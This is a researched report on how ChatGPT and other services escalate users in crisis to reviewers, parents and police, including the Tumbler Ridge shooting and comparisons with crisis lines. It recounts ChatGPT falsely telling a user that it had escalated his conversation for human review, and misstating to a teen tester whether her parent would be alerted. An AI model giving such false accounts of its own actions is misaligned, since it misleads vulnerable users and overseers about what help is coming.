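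Measurements would show how many cases took longer than an hour, by how much, and how many flags reviewers dismissed. Common Sense Media's October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, says OpenAI has published no safety data on individual features that would let a parent, school or independent evaluator check what the company said when it launched its teen product.

Even if review times were measured, fast reviews could be due to low enrolment, because reviewing cases within an hour is much easier when few people are enrolled. Suppose 1% of the 1.8 million users who may show signs of suicidal planning each week had a Trusted Contact. With a perfect detector, reviewing their cases would take about 100 reviewers, compared with 10,000 if all 1.8 million had one.

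Enrolment in Trusted Contact may well be low, since the user has to find the setting, choose a person, and wait for that person to accept. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, looked for the feature four months after its launch and reports that setting it up may be challenging for someone in crisis. Someone who first thinks of it on the night of a crisis will probably get no benefit from it that night.

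### A small team and millions of messages

The main public account of the reviewers at work is an investigation supported by the Pulitzer Center. It describes a tiny group reviewing millions of ChatGPT messages and unable to keep up. According to its title, the team reads the darkest chats "too late to help". One woman, Sarah, used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living.

The accusation is plausible, since OpenAI calls its own review teams small. But a team that ranks its cases well can reach the most urgent ones quickly even when it is behind overall. Only response times broken down by urgency would show whether OpenAI's teams do this.

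*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked internal documents that other people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of which contain sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Privacy is still a good reason to limit crisis review, but a weaker one if some users already lose that privacy so that OpenAI can improve its product.

### Two alerts from 450 prompts

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study tools that it switches on for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media had already been testing ChatGPT with teenage accounts that summer, so it repeated its prompts after the launch. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts in total, on topics including homework, friendship and mental health. Child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or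 a professional.

| Test | Prompts | Needing a crisis resource | Parent alerts | When they arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked 13-year-old's account, before launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level message |
| Another linked 13-year-old's account, after launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |
| More than a dozen new linked accounts | Conversations of up to an hour | Explicit disclosures in every conversation | 0 | – |

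The ratio that news coverage concentrated on, two alerts from 450 prompts, is a poor guide to how many crises the system misses. The prompts all went through a single account, and a parent would not want 251 separate alerts about one child. Some prompts also concerned conditions that the alerts are not meant to cover. For that account, the feature arguably did what OpenAI had promised, because it sent one alert about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, both within OpenAI's one-hour target.

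It did so only once, though, even as the testers kept raising both topics. A parent who missed the first text would not have received another. Neither alert included the time of the conversation that prompted it, so a parent couldn't tell whether their child had written the message minutes or hours earlier.

The three-day delay before the launch may have happened because the software missed the early disclosures and caught a later one, rather than because the review was slow. In that case, OpenAI's records might show an alert sent within the hour, even though the parent was alerted three days after the first disclosure.

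### The new accounts

The results from the new accounts are more worrying because no parent account received any notification. Testers played four invented teenagers: a suicidal 14-year-old with an abusive father, a 13-year-old who self-harmed, and two older girls with eating disorders. They used several accounts for each persona, for fixed periods ranging from under five minutes to 45 minutes or an hour, and made explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges.

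One of OpenAI's two objections was that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. This objection is weak for the headline figure, because all 450 of the prompts it covers came after 18 August. It may be stronger for the two personas with eating disorders, because alerts about eating disorders only went live on 10 September.

The other was that linking a parent to a teenager can take several hours, because OpenAI first confirms the parent's identity. Its representative asked Tech Times UK to imagine the company connecting a teenager to the wrong parent, "or even worse, a bad actor". The precaution is reasonable, since an abuser who received a child's alerts could do a great deal of harm.

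Common Sense Media then checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than the required three hours or so and others for longer. It stands by its interpretation. The lack of alerts is stronger evidence if more of the accounts had been linked long enough. If the feature catches half of such conversations, the chance of getting no alerts would be about 3% with five properly linked accounts, but 25% with two.

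Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of any one message. The number of messages might explain the results just as well. If every crisis-level message had a 1% chance of setting off an alert, an account that sent 251 of them would have a 92% chance of at least one alert, while a teenager who sent 20 in one evening would have an 18% chance. The accounts also differed in price, since the new ones were free and the one that produced alerts after the launch was paid.

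Under either explanation, the teenagers most likely to go unnoticed are those who have used ChatGPT for homework all year and then mention suicide for the first time. Bryan and colleagues' findings on patients whose risk rose within a day suggest that such cases are common.

The test can't show at which stage the cases were missed. The software may never have flagged the conversations, or a reviewer may have read them and decided against an alert, perhaps after recognising that they were scripted. A company would fix the first problem with a better classifier or a lower threshold, and the second with different instructions or more time for reviewers. The test also doesn't measure false alarms, so it can't show how many families would receive needless alerts if OpenAI made the system more sensitive.

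### Who is out of reach

OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says that a teenager can unlink from a parent at any time, which also stops the alerts. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't adopt them.

Teenagers who register as adults are even harder to reach. OpenAI says it estimates users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss and when they are active. Common Sense Media tested this with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days about subjects such as middle-school coursework, puberty and summer camp. Testers also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. An earlier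 evaluation by the Family Online Safety Institute in November 2025 also found problems with age checks and delayed enforcement, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

These gaps compound. If a third of at-risk teenagers had linked accounts, the system flagged half of those teenagers' crises, and reviewers approved nine in ten flags, parents would hear about 15% of all at-risk teenagers' crises, even if review were twice as fast.

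Parents may not realise how limited the coverage is. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, says that parents who take the company's announcements at face value will expect the chatbot to tell them if their child is in trouble. These parents could take the absence of an alert as evidence that all is well. This form of automation bias could make them less watchful than they were before the feature existed.

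### Why some smaller apps respond faster

For comparison, Common Sense Media says that when it tested AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A call is also harder to miss than a text. But these apps as a group are not safe. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), which covered more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps, rated one of the most popular an unacceptable risk.

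Detection is easier for a specialist app because a larger share of its users are at risk. At ChatGPT's base rate, about one in eight flags from the detector in the earlier staffing example would be correct. If 5% of an app's users were at risk, an illustrative figure, about 83% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Such an app could phone parents with little or no review and be right most of the time.

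This doesn't excuse an hour of explicit conversation without an alert. A general-purpose chatbot could treat explicit disclosures differently from vague ones, since a flag should be much more likely to be correct when a 14-year-old has asked for a plan to end her life.

### What the teenager reads in the meantime

While a case waits for review, the chatbot's reply is the only help the user gets. Common Sense Media compared replies to the same 201 crisis-level prompts on 13-year-olds' linked accounts before and after the launch.

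| Share of replies that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline, when the prompt concerned suicide or self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or help testers hide self-harm. The changes may not come from the teen settings, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September. More replies mentioned a trusted adult, which is useful for teenagers who have one but less useful for the persona whose father was abusive.

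The decline in questions may matter more for human review. Before the launch, nearly all replies to crisis-level prompts contained a question, usually a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, 13% did. The answers help a clinician judge how urgent a case is, and presumably do the same for a reviewer reading the conversation later. Without them, a reviewer may have to decide whether to alert a parent based on one ambiguous sentence.

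ChatGPT also included crisis resources in 27 of its replies to 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the psychiatrists judged that none of the prompts warranted them. Teenagers who often see a helpline number may stop reading it.

### When a user asks for a person

Some users try to start the escalation themselves. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines what happened to one of them, Allan Brooks. Steven Adler, who spent four years at OpenAI, where he worked on safety research, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, with Brooks's permission.

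In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. According to Fortune (2025), he had no history of mental illness and believed this for about three weeks before he stopped, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

Brooks then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review. When he asked whether that was true, ChatGPT said his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that ChatGPT had triggered another manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it said the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident.

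These claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not request a human review or see whether the company's systems had flagged anything. Futurism reports that the claims were convincing enough that Adler, despite his years at OpenAI, wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left.

Brooks was no longer in acute danger by then and was sceptical enough to check, but someone in the middle of a crisis might not check. A person who believes a reviewer is already reading the conversation has less reason to call a helpline or wake a relative, so a false promise of escalation could be worse than no promise. Adler also describes a distressed man who believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and later died in a confrontation with police.

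Brooks next wrote to OpenAI's support team to report "a deeply troubling experience". The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he asked for immediate escalation to the safety or legal team, he received a generic message about chatbots making mistakes. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, with no better result. Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, because its support team receives an enormous number of messages and many of its staff aren't equipped to deal with users in crisis.

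The company's formal reporting channel in Europe also did poorly in a small test. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, set up an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's EU web form to report harmful content from ChatGPT. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports from one account can't establish a general response rate, but a channel that normally worked would be unlikely to leave 19 unanswered.

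Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. Brooks's conversation dates from 2025, and later models may no longer falsely claim to have escalated a conversation. In September 2026, however, Common Sense Media recorded the opposite error, when ChatGPT told a 16-year-old tester that it would not contact her parents, although her account was linked to a parent's and safety notifications were on.

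Some teenagers would surely say less if they knew about the alerts, and OpenAI may worry about that. But it already takes that risk with adults. Before anyone reviews an adult's case, the user is warned that ChatGPT may notify their Trusted Contact. A teenager who relies on a promise of secrecy and then finds out that a parent was alerted may not confide in a person or a chatbot the next time.

### How other companies compare

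Meta, like OpenAI, sends self-harm alerts to parents. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including some that involve chatbots, according to TechRepublic. Anthropic instead shows the user a banner in Claude, without waiting for a reviewer. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, decided in late 2025 to stop users under 18 from holding open-ended chats. That removes the need for an alert when the company knows the user's age, but a teenager who passes as an adult can still hold these chats.

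A parent alert works only if the accounts are linked, the flag gets through review, and the parent is safe to tell, while a banner depends on the user acting on it. A company could easily use both, and OpenAI combines helpline numbers with its alerts.

Outside researchers have compared the companies mainly on what their chatbots say. Common Sense Media (2025), working with Stanford psychiatrists, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. All four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but they consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. These failures matter for escalation if the software that raises flags also misses those conditions. The 2026 alert test covered only ChatGPT, so its poor results don't show that OpenAI's alerts are worse than Meta's.

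To compare the products fairly, testers would send the same scripted crises through each one, using accounts linked well in advance, and record whether an alert arrived and how long it took. They would also send harmless conversations, because otherwise a company could get the best score by alerting parents about everything. Until someone does this, most of the information about review teams will come from the companies. Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*, warns that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

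## What did human review decide before the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

Outsiders know little about how OpenAI's reviewers decide individual cases. The main exception is a case from June 2025, in which staff read a user's conversations about gun violence, banned the account and decided not to tell the police. The case became public because the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people eight months later.

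The attack took place on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, Canada. Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. People had read the case months before the attack, so a slow review queue cannot explain what went wrong.

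### The decision in June 2025

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). After an automated system detected the account, reviewers found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, but they found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for referring her to the police.

OpenAI has also confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report with more detail on the internal debate. Over several days, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers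 declined.

Survivors and victims' families make stronger claims in their lawsuits. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that they allege OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The plaintiffs say the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

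| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Software flagged the account, people reviewed it and OpenAI banned it | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Staff considered a police referral and decided against it | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| About a dozen employees took part, and some urged a referral | Reported by The Wall Street Journal |
| Investigators found a credible threat and recommended a referral | Alleged in the lawsuits |
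| Lehane's team overruled the investigators | Alleged in the lawsuits; OpenAI denies that Lehane was involved |

Until a court releases an authenticated transcript, outsiders can't tell how alarming the messages would have looked to a reviewer who didn't know a shooting would follow. In September 2026 Mother Jones published a vivid account of what it says were the conversations, but The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources.

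### A test of what would happen soon

An OpenAI spokesperson said the threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The risk was probably not imminent in June 2025, eight months before the attack. US prosecutors date the detailed preparations to November. If the rule required reviewers to decide whether Van Rootselaar was about to attack someone, "no" may well have been the right answer.

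An imminence test misses almost every slow plan. Suppose a reviewer thinks a user has a 5% chance of attacking someone within a year, which would be extraordinarily high. If the risk is the same every week, the chance of an attack in the coming week is only about 0.1%, so the case fails the test. It would pass only shortly before the attack, once the user had settled on a date.

By then OpenAI would have banned the account and would no longer see what the user wrote there. An imminence test could work for a company that keeps watching an account until the danger becomes clearer. But if the company bans the account immediately, reviewers get one chance to judge the case, long before the evidence is likely to be strongest.

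### Who decided

If The Wall Street Journal's account is right, some of the reviewers read the messages and formed their own view rather than rubber-stamping. They argued for a more serious response than the company chose, but they lacked the authority to act on their view.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He also denied that political or public relations considerations played any role. His quoted statement does not make clear whether the investigators recommended a referral. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department both report to him, so the same executive oversees threat assessment and the company's legal position. An investigator who disagreed therefore had no independent person to appeal to, though this isn't evidence of bad faith.

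Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems. Marple left before this case arose, so his criticism is about the arrangement in general, not what happened in June 2025.

### The second account

Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

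The ban therefore did not stop her from using ChatGPT, and it separated her later conversations from the earlier ones that had worried reviewers. A message that looks mild on its own might look more serious to a reviewer who knows why the company banned the same person before, but the reviewer can make that connection only if the software has linked the accounts.

*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report alleging that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If the report is right and those conversations took place on the second account, OpenAI missed another chance to detect the danger. This would be a failure of detection rather than human review, since the company says it did not know about the account and nobody has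 suggested that a reviewer read the conversations.

### Nothing between a ban and the police

In June 2025 OpenAI could ban a user who seemed dangerous to others, or ban the user and also call the police. A ban alone did very little to protect anyone the user might hurt, and the people who made the decision thought calling the police was too drastic. A graduated system of responses is supposed to include an option between those two.

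Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI flagged her account, young enough for a parent alert, but the company had no parental controls then. It introduced them that autumn, after she had turned 18, and began alerting parents to bans for violence only in July 2026. An alert would also have required her account to be linked to a parent's. Even if her mother had received one, it's hard to say what she would have done, since she already knew that her child was seriously ill.

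OpenAI has since added some milder responses. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. The company is also working on alerts to tell parents about a pause. For an adult, however, these steps involve only the user and the company. Trusted Contact covers self-harm, so OpenAI has no comparable way to warn a relative that an adult may hurt someone else.

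OpenAI could also have reviewed the case again later, which would have taken little effort in this instance. A reviewer who finds a threat credible but not imminent could set a date to check whether the user has returned under another account or the company's criteria have changed.

### Would a call have prevented the attack?

The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). Premier David Eby had earlier said that it looked as if OpenAI could have prevented the shooting (Depner, 2026).

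Police had already answered several mental health calls about Van Rootselaar, and she had been in hospital more than once under the province's Mental Health Act. The last police visit, in spring 2025, concerned her mental health and self-harm. At some point in the previous two years, officers had seized guns from the home, then returned them after the lawful owner petitioned for them.

This history weakens the province's claim, because earlier warnings had not led to lasting protection. A report from a chatbot company might have led to one more visit, a conversation with the family and a note in the file. Van Rootselaar may not have had a definite plan for officers to find in June, since messages in the FBI's criminal complaint suggest she was still comparing possible targets in August.

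The return of the guns is the best argument that a referral could have made a difference. A relative said that police gave them back only about a month before the attack. If that is right, a referral from June would have been on file for months when an official decided whether to return them. An official who knew that the teenager in the house had spent days describing gun violence might well have refused.

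It isn't settled whether those guns were used in the attack. Days afterward, the RCMP said it had never seized the main weapon used at the school. The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter’s guns, including ‘SKS’ once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) reports FBI evidence suggesting otherwise. It also reports that Van Rootselaar allegedly stole guns and ammunition from the family safe. In November, a court filing repeated the claim that police had returned a gun later used in the attack.

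If there was a 50% chance that police would have acted on a referral, and a 40% chance that their action would have kept guns away from her until February, the referral would have had a 20% chance of preventing the attack. Both numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how the province can be right that a call *could* have prevented the killings even if it probably wouldn't have.

Other people and companies also had warnings. Holliday (2026), in *‘I shot them’*, reports that US prosecutors have charged James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Washington state, with conspiracy. Van Rootselaar allegedly told him in August 2025, two months after the ban, that she wanted to carry out the deadliest mass shooting in Canadian history. They kept in contact on the messaging platform Discord, which reported the conversation to the authorities shortly after the attack. She had also allegedly simulated a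 shopping mall shooting on the gaming platform Roblox.

The messages on Discord were much more specific than anything OpenAI has confirmed seeing, and they continued until the day of the attack. A referral from Discord in December or January would probably have had a better chance of preventing the attack than one from OpenAI in June. That referral would have required a person or a program to notice a private conversation between two people, neither of whom wanted to report it.

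### What changed afterwards

The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. Federal ministers met company representatives in Ottawa two weeks later and called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. OpenAI sent its letter two days after that.

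In it, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, periodic checks of the thresholds OpenAI's software uses, and referrals to local support. She also wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time to be referred. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

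Yet the wording of the threshold has changed little. In April 2026 OpenAI said that it notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company now reaches the opposite decision on the same account, so the public can learn very little from the wording about which cases it will refer to the police.

At least part of the revision must have come before the shooting, because O'Leary wrote on 26 February, 16 days after the attack, that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago". If the looser criteria were already in force and OpenAI had reviewed recent bans against them, it might have referred Van Rootselaar while she was still alive. O'Leary mentioned no such review in the letter.

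Canada has been slower to change its laws. The Online Harms Act, an earlier federal bill aimed at social media companies and not chatbots, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. One model is the EU's Digital Services Act, whose duty to report life-threatening crimes also covers those that are likely but not imminent. That threshold is lower than OpenAI's, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether to apply it to private conversations with a chatbot.

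Much of the pressure has come from lawsuits instead. Families filed seven in April 2026, and The New York Times (2026) reports that survivors filed 30 more in September. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the April plaintiffs also blame GPT-4o, the model Van Rootselaar allegedly used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The lawsuits may establish who decided not to alert them, because the plaintiffs can ask the court for internal messages that OpenAI has no other reason to publish.

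### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is about two a day, or one for every six million weekly users. In the first half of the year, it sent NCMEC an average of about 63,000 child-safety reports a quarter. Police seldom start the process themselves. Governments made only 28 emergency requests for user data in those six months.

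OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many cases it had considered, which countries received the referrals, how many referrals led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

Without this information, the same number of referrals could come from a very good system or a very poor one. Two companies might each review 2,000 serious cases, 100 of which involve someone who will attack if nobody intervenes, and each refer 200 people. One company's referrals might include 80 of the 100 attackers, and the other's only five.

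A count of referrals also leaves out cases like Tumbler Ridge, in which OpenAI decided not to refer the user. To learn whether the company has fixed that problem, the public would need to know how often managers reject investigators' recommendations to refer, and what happens to those users later. The time between the flag and the referral also matters.

OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence, one of them about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. Authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

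Those dates put the start of his detention around 20 June, so the referral must have come before July and isn't one of the 200 that OpenAI described. His lawyer denies that the boy is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only the boy's messages, without the chatbot's replies. That could matter because the replies may show whether a user was planning something, writing fiction or following the chatbot's lead. The referral may well have saved the boy's life, but an arrest can't prove that it did.

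OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing outcomes or further referral counts.

### The case against a lower threshold

Reviewers see many people who describe violence, and almost none of them will commit it, so warning signs that seem obvious after an attack are hard to pick out beforehand. Suppose OpenAI bans 1,000 accounts a month for violent conversations and one of those users will later attack a school. If the company refers all 1,000 to police and each referral takes eight hours of police time, the work would occupy about 50 full-time officers. Those officers would struggle to choose between cases that look alike, as detectives who handle child-abuse reports already do.

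Each visit also carries some danger. OpenAI told The Globe and Mail that referring people to the police too often could distress a young person when officers arrive unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims. The harm can be worse than distress. In February 2026 a man in Hartford, Connecticut, called the police during a mental health crisis and said he was going to harm himself. Officers were talking to him when another officer arrived and, within 30 seconds, shot him as the man approached with a knife. He died a few days later.

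Deaths like this are a reason to send better-trained responders, but they probably don't determine where the threshold should be. In the invented example, suppose a visit has a 50% chance of stopping an attack that would kill eight people. The 1,000 visits would then save four lives on average, and police would have to kill someone in one visit out of 250 to cancel the benefit. Real visits are surely much less deadly than that, though most real attacks would also kill fewer people. An unannounced visit was even less of a concern in Van Rootselaar's case, because officers had been to her home several times.

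The loss of privacy affects many more people. Strangers would read the other 999 users' conversations, and the police would receive their names. Some of these users were writing stories, and others had frightening thoughts they didn't want to act on. As with the 988 line, fear of the police may also keep people from mentioning such thoughts. This objection applies to any threshold, but it becomes stronger as referrals become more common.

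A company could make fewer false reports if it knew what the police know. In June 2025 OpenAI had evidence of violent thoughts, while the RCMP knew about the mental health calls and the police visits to the home. Reviewers couldn't easily judge whether the threat was credible without knowing whether she had access to guns. Suppose a history like hers is 50 times more common among banned users who go on to attack than among the rest. Finding such a history in police records would then raise the probability of an attack from 0.1% to about 5%. If the company reported only users with that history, it would make about 20 false reports for every real one instead of 999.

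Officers could make that check without visiting anyone, but OpenAI would still have to give them the names of all 1,000 users, and people who had once called for help in a crisis would come under more suspicion for having done so. The contact point that O'Leary promised is only for passing on cases that OpenAI has already decided to refer.

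## Where do trained responders reach people quickly?

OpenAI's staff had days to discuss Jesse Van Rootselaar's messages. Crisis lines work much faster, and the best connect a caller to a trained person in under ten seconds. Software and staffing explain part of that speed. The rest comes from circumstances most chatbot companies don't share, above all that the caller has asked to talk to someone.

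### A telehealth company's messages

Cerebral, an American company, provides online mental health care to more than 200,000 patients. Patients can message their care team about appointments and medication, and some also send messages when they are in crisis. An internal analysis found that replies to chat messages took more than nine hours on average.

*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector that Cerebral built to find urgent messages. A filter first selects messages containing any of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness". A statistical model, trained on about 1,200 labelled messages, then scores each one. Every ten minutes a script posts the high-scoring messages to a chat channel, where crisis specialists read them. Each post links to the patient's medical record.

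In October 2022 patients sent 102,471 messages, and about one in 180 was a potential crisis, which could mean suicidal thoughts, self-injury, domestic violence or thoughts of killing someone. The detector caught about 97% of these, and 66% of its flags were correct. The median time from a patient's message to a specialist's decision was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. Specialists typically took a minute or less of that time. The rest passed before the software posted the message, so running the script more often would probably have saved several minutes.

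The specialists were probably quick because they had little to read. The published figures imply about 800 flags in the month, or 25 a day. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thinking. A detector with the same error rates would raise far more flags there, and a much smaller share of them, about 16%, would be correct.

Cerebral also decided openly how many false alarms it would tolerate. The researchers asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many harmless messages they would read to avoid missing one real crisis, and the group settled on 20. A message is therefore worth flagging if the chance of a crisis is above one in 21 (just under 5%).

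The improvement is probably smaller than a comparison of nine hours with ten minutes suggests. Nine hours is an average, which a few very long waits can inflate, while ten minutes is a median. The measured time also ends when a specialist labels the message, not when someone reaches the patient, and the study didn't measure whether fewer patients came to harm. Several of the researchers worked for Cerebral. The researchers counted a crisis as missed only if other staff later noticed it, so the true sensitivity could be lower.

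This is also an early system. It missed one message because "tired of being alive" wasn't on its list of phrases, a mistake a current language model would be much less likely to make.

### Sorting people who will all get an answer

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose trained volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. Its software scans incoming texts and moves the most worrying to the front of the queue. Swaminathan and colleagues report that this cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three. The minimum wait among the slowest quarter fell from 35 minutes to 11. The service aims to send high-risk texters a personal reply within 30 seconds and everyone else within five minutes, according to Experience Magazine.

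Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes the night of 1 December 2017, when a viral Instagram post brought in a record number of texters. One of them wrote that they had just taken an overdose. The software put that message at the top of the queue, a counselor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services located the texter within an hour. The organisation chose this example itself, so it shows what the system can do rather than what it usually does. Hundreds of volunteers also joined in to help that evening, a reserve that a review team of fixed size doesn't have.

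Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* says that an earlier model identified texters at imminent risk with 90.2% accuracy. That figure can mislead, because if one texter in 20 were at imminent risk, a program that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate. The comparison with the previous model is more useful. False alarms fell by 52% and the miss rate by 13%.

A miss also does less damage here than at a chatbot company. A texter whose score is too low waits longer but is still in line for a volunteer, and staff at Cerebral eventually read the messages that the detector missed. When ChatGPT's classifier misses a conversation, no reviewer will come across it later.

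### Calls, texts and chats to 988

The 988 line has published more about its waiting times than any chatbot company has. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, covers July 2022 to September 2025.

| Contact method | Average wait, best to worst month | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 31 to 39 seconds | Rose from 83% to 90% |
| Text | 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes | Between 82% and 100% |
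| Online chat | 27 seconds to more than 4 minutes | Between 70% and 99% |

A half-minute wait is short enough even for many crises in which people act within five minutes of deciding, provided they call. Texts and chats are less reliable because their conversations last longer, which ties up counselors, and because some states don't staff them around the clock. Waits grew in June and July 2024 when the number of texts and chats jumped. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) reports that waits for both still varied widely in the 2025 fiscal year.

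The average wait times leave out calls that ended before a counselor answered. In September 2025, people made about 460,000 calls to 988. Counselors answered 90% of them, and the other 46,000 or so ended first, some because callers changed their minds or lost their connection. The averages also leave out the time before a caller chooses a service from the menu, according to *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, a page from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the line.

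The line is fast partly because the system generally passes a call to a national backup center if a local center doesn't answer within two minutes, or within five for a text or chat. People who are passed on lose some of the local counselors' knowledge of nearby clinics and mobile crisis teams. The backup centers work only in English, so people who ask for help in Spanish have no such time limit and may keep waiting.

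The share of calls answered also varies by state, and in September 2025 it ranged from about 57% to 100%. More recent figures count only calls answered within the caller's own state. In May 2026 these ranged from 62% in the District of Columbia to 99% in Mississippi and Rhode Island, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). A low in-state figure means that more calls go to backup centers, but not necessarily that more go unanswered. In Alabama, the average wait fell from 46 seconds to 17 between July 2022 and June 2026, and the share of calls answered in the state rose from 68% to 93%, according to the Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026).

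The 988 line has improved on its predecessor, which answered only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts in 2020. The move to 988 brought more than $1.5 billion in extra funding. The Veterans Crisis Line, which the Department of Veterans Affairs staffs with about 1,150 of its own employees, is faster than 988. In the 2025 fiscal year, it answered calls in an average of 8.6 seconds and texts in 27.1 seconds.

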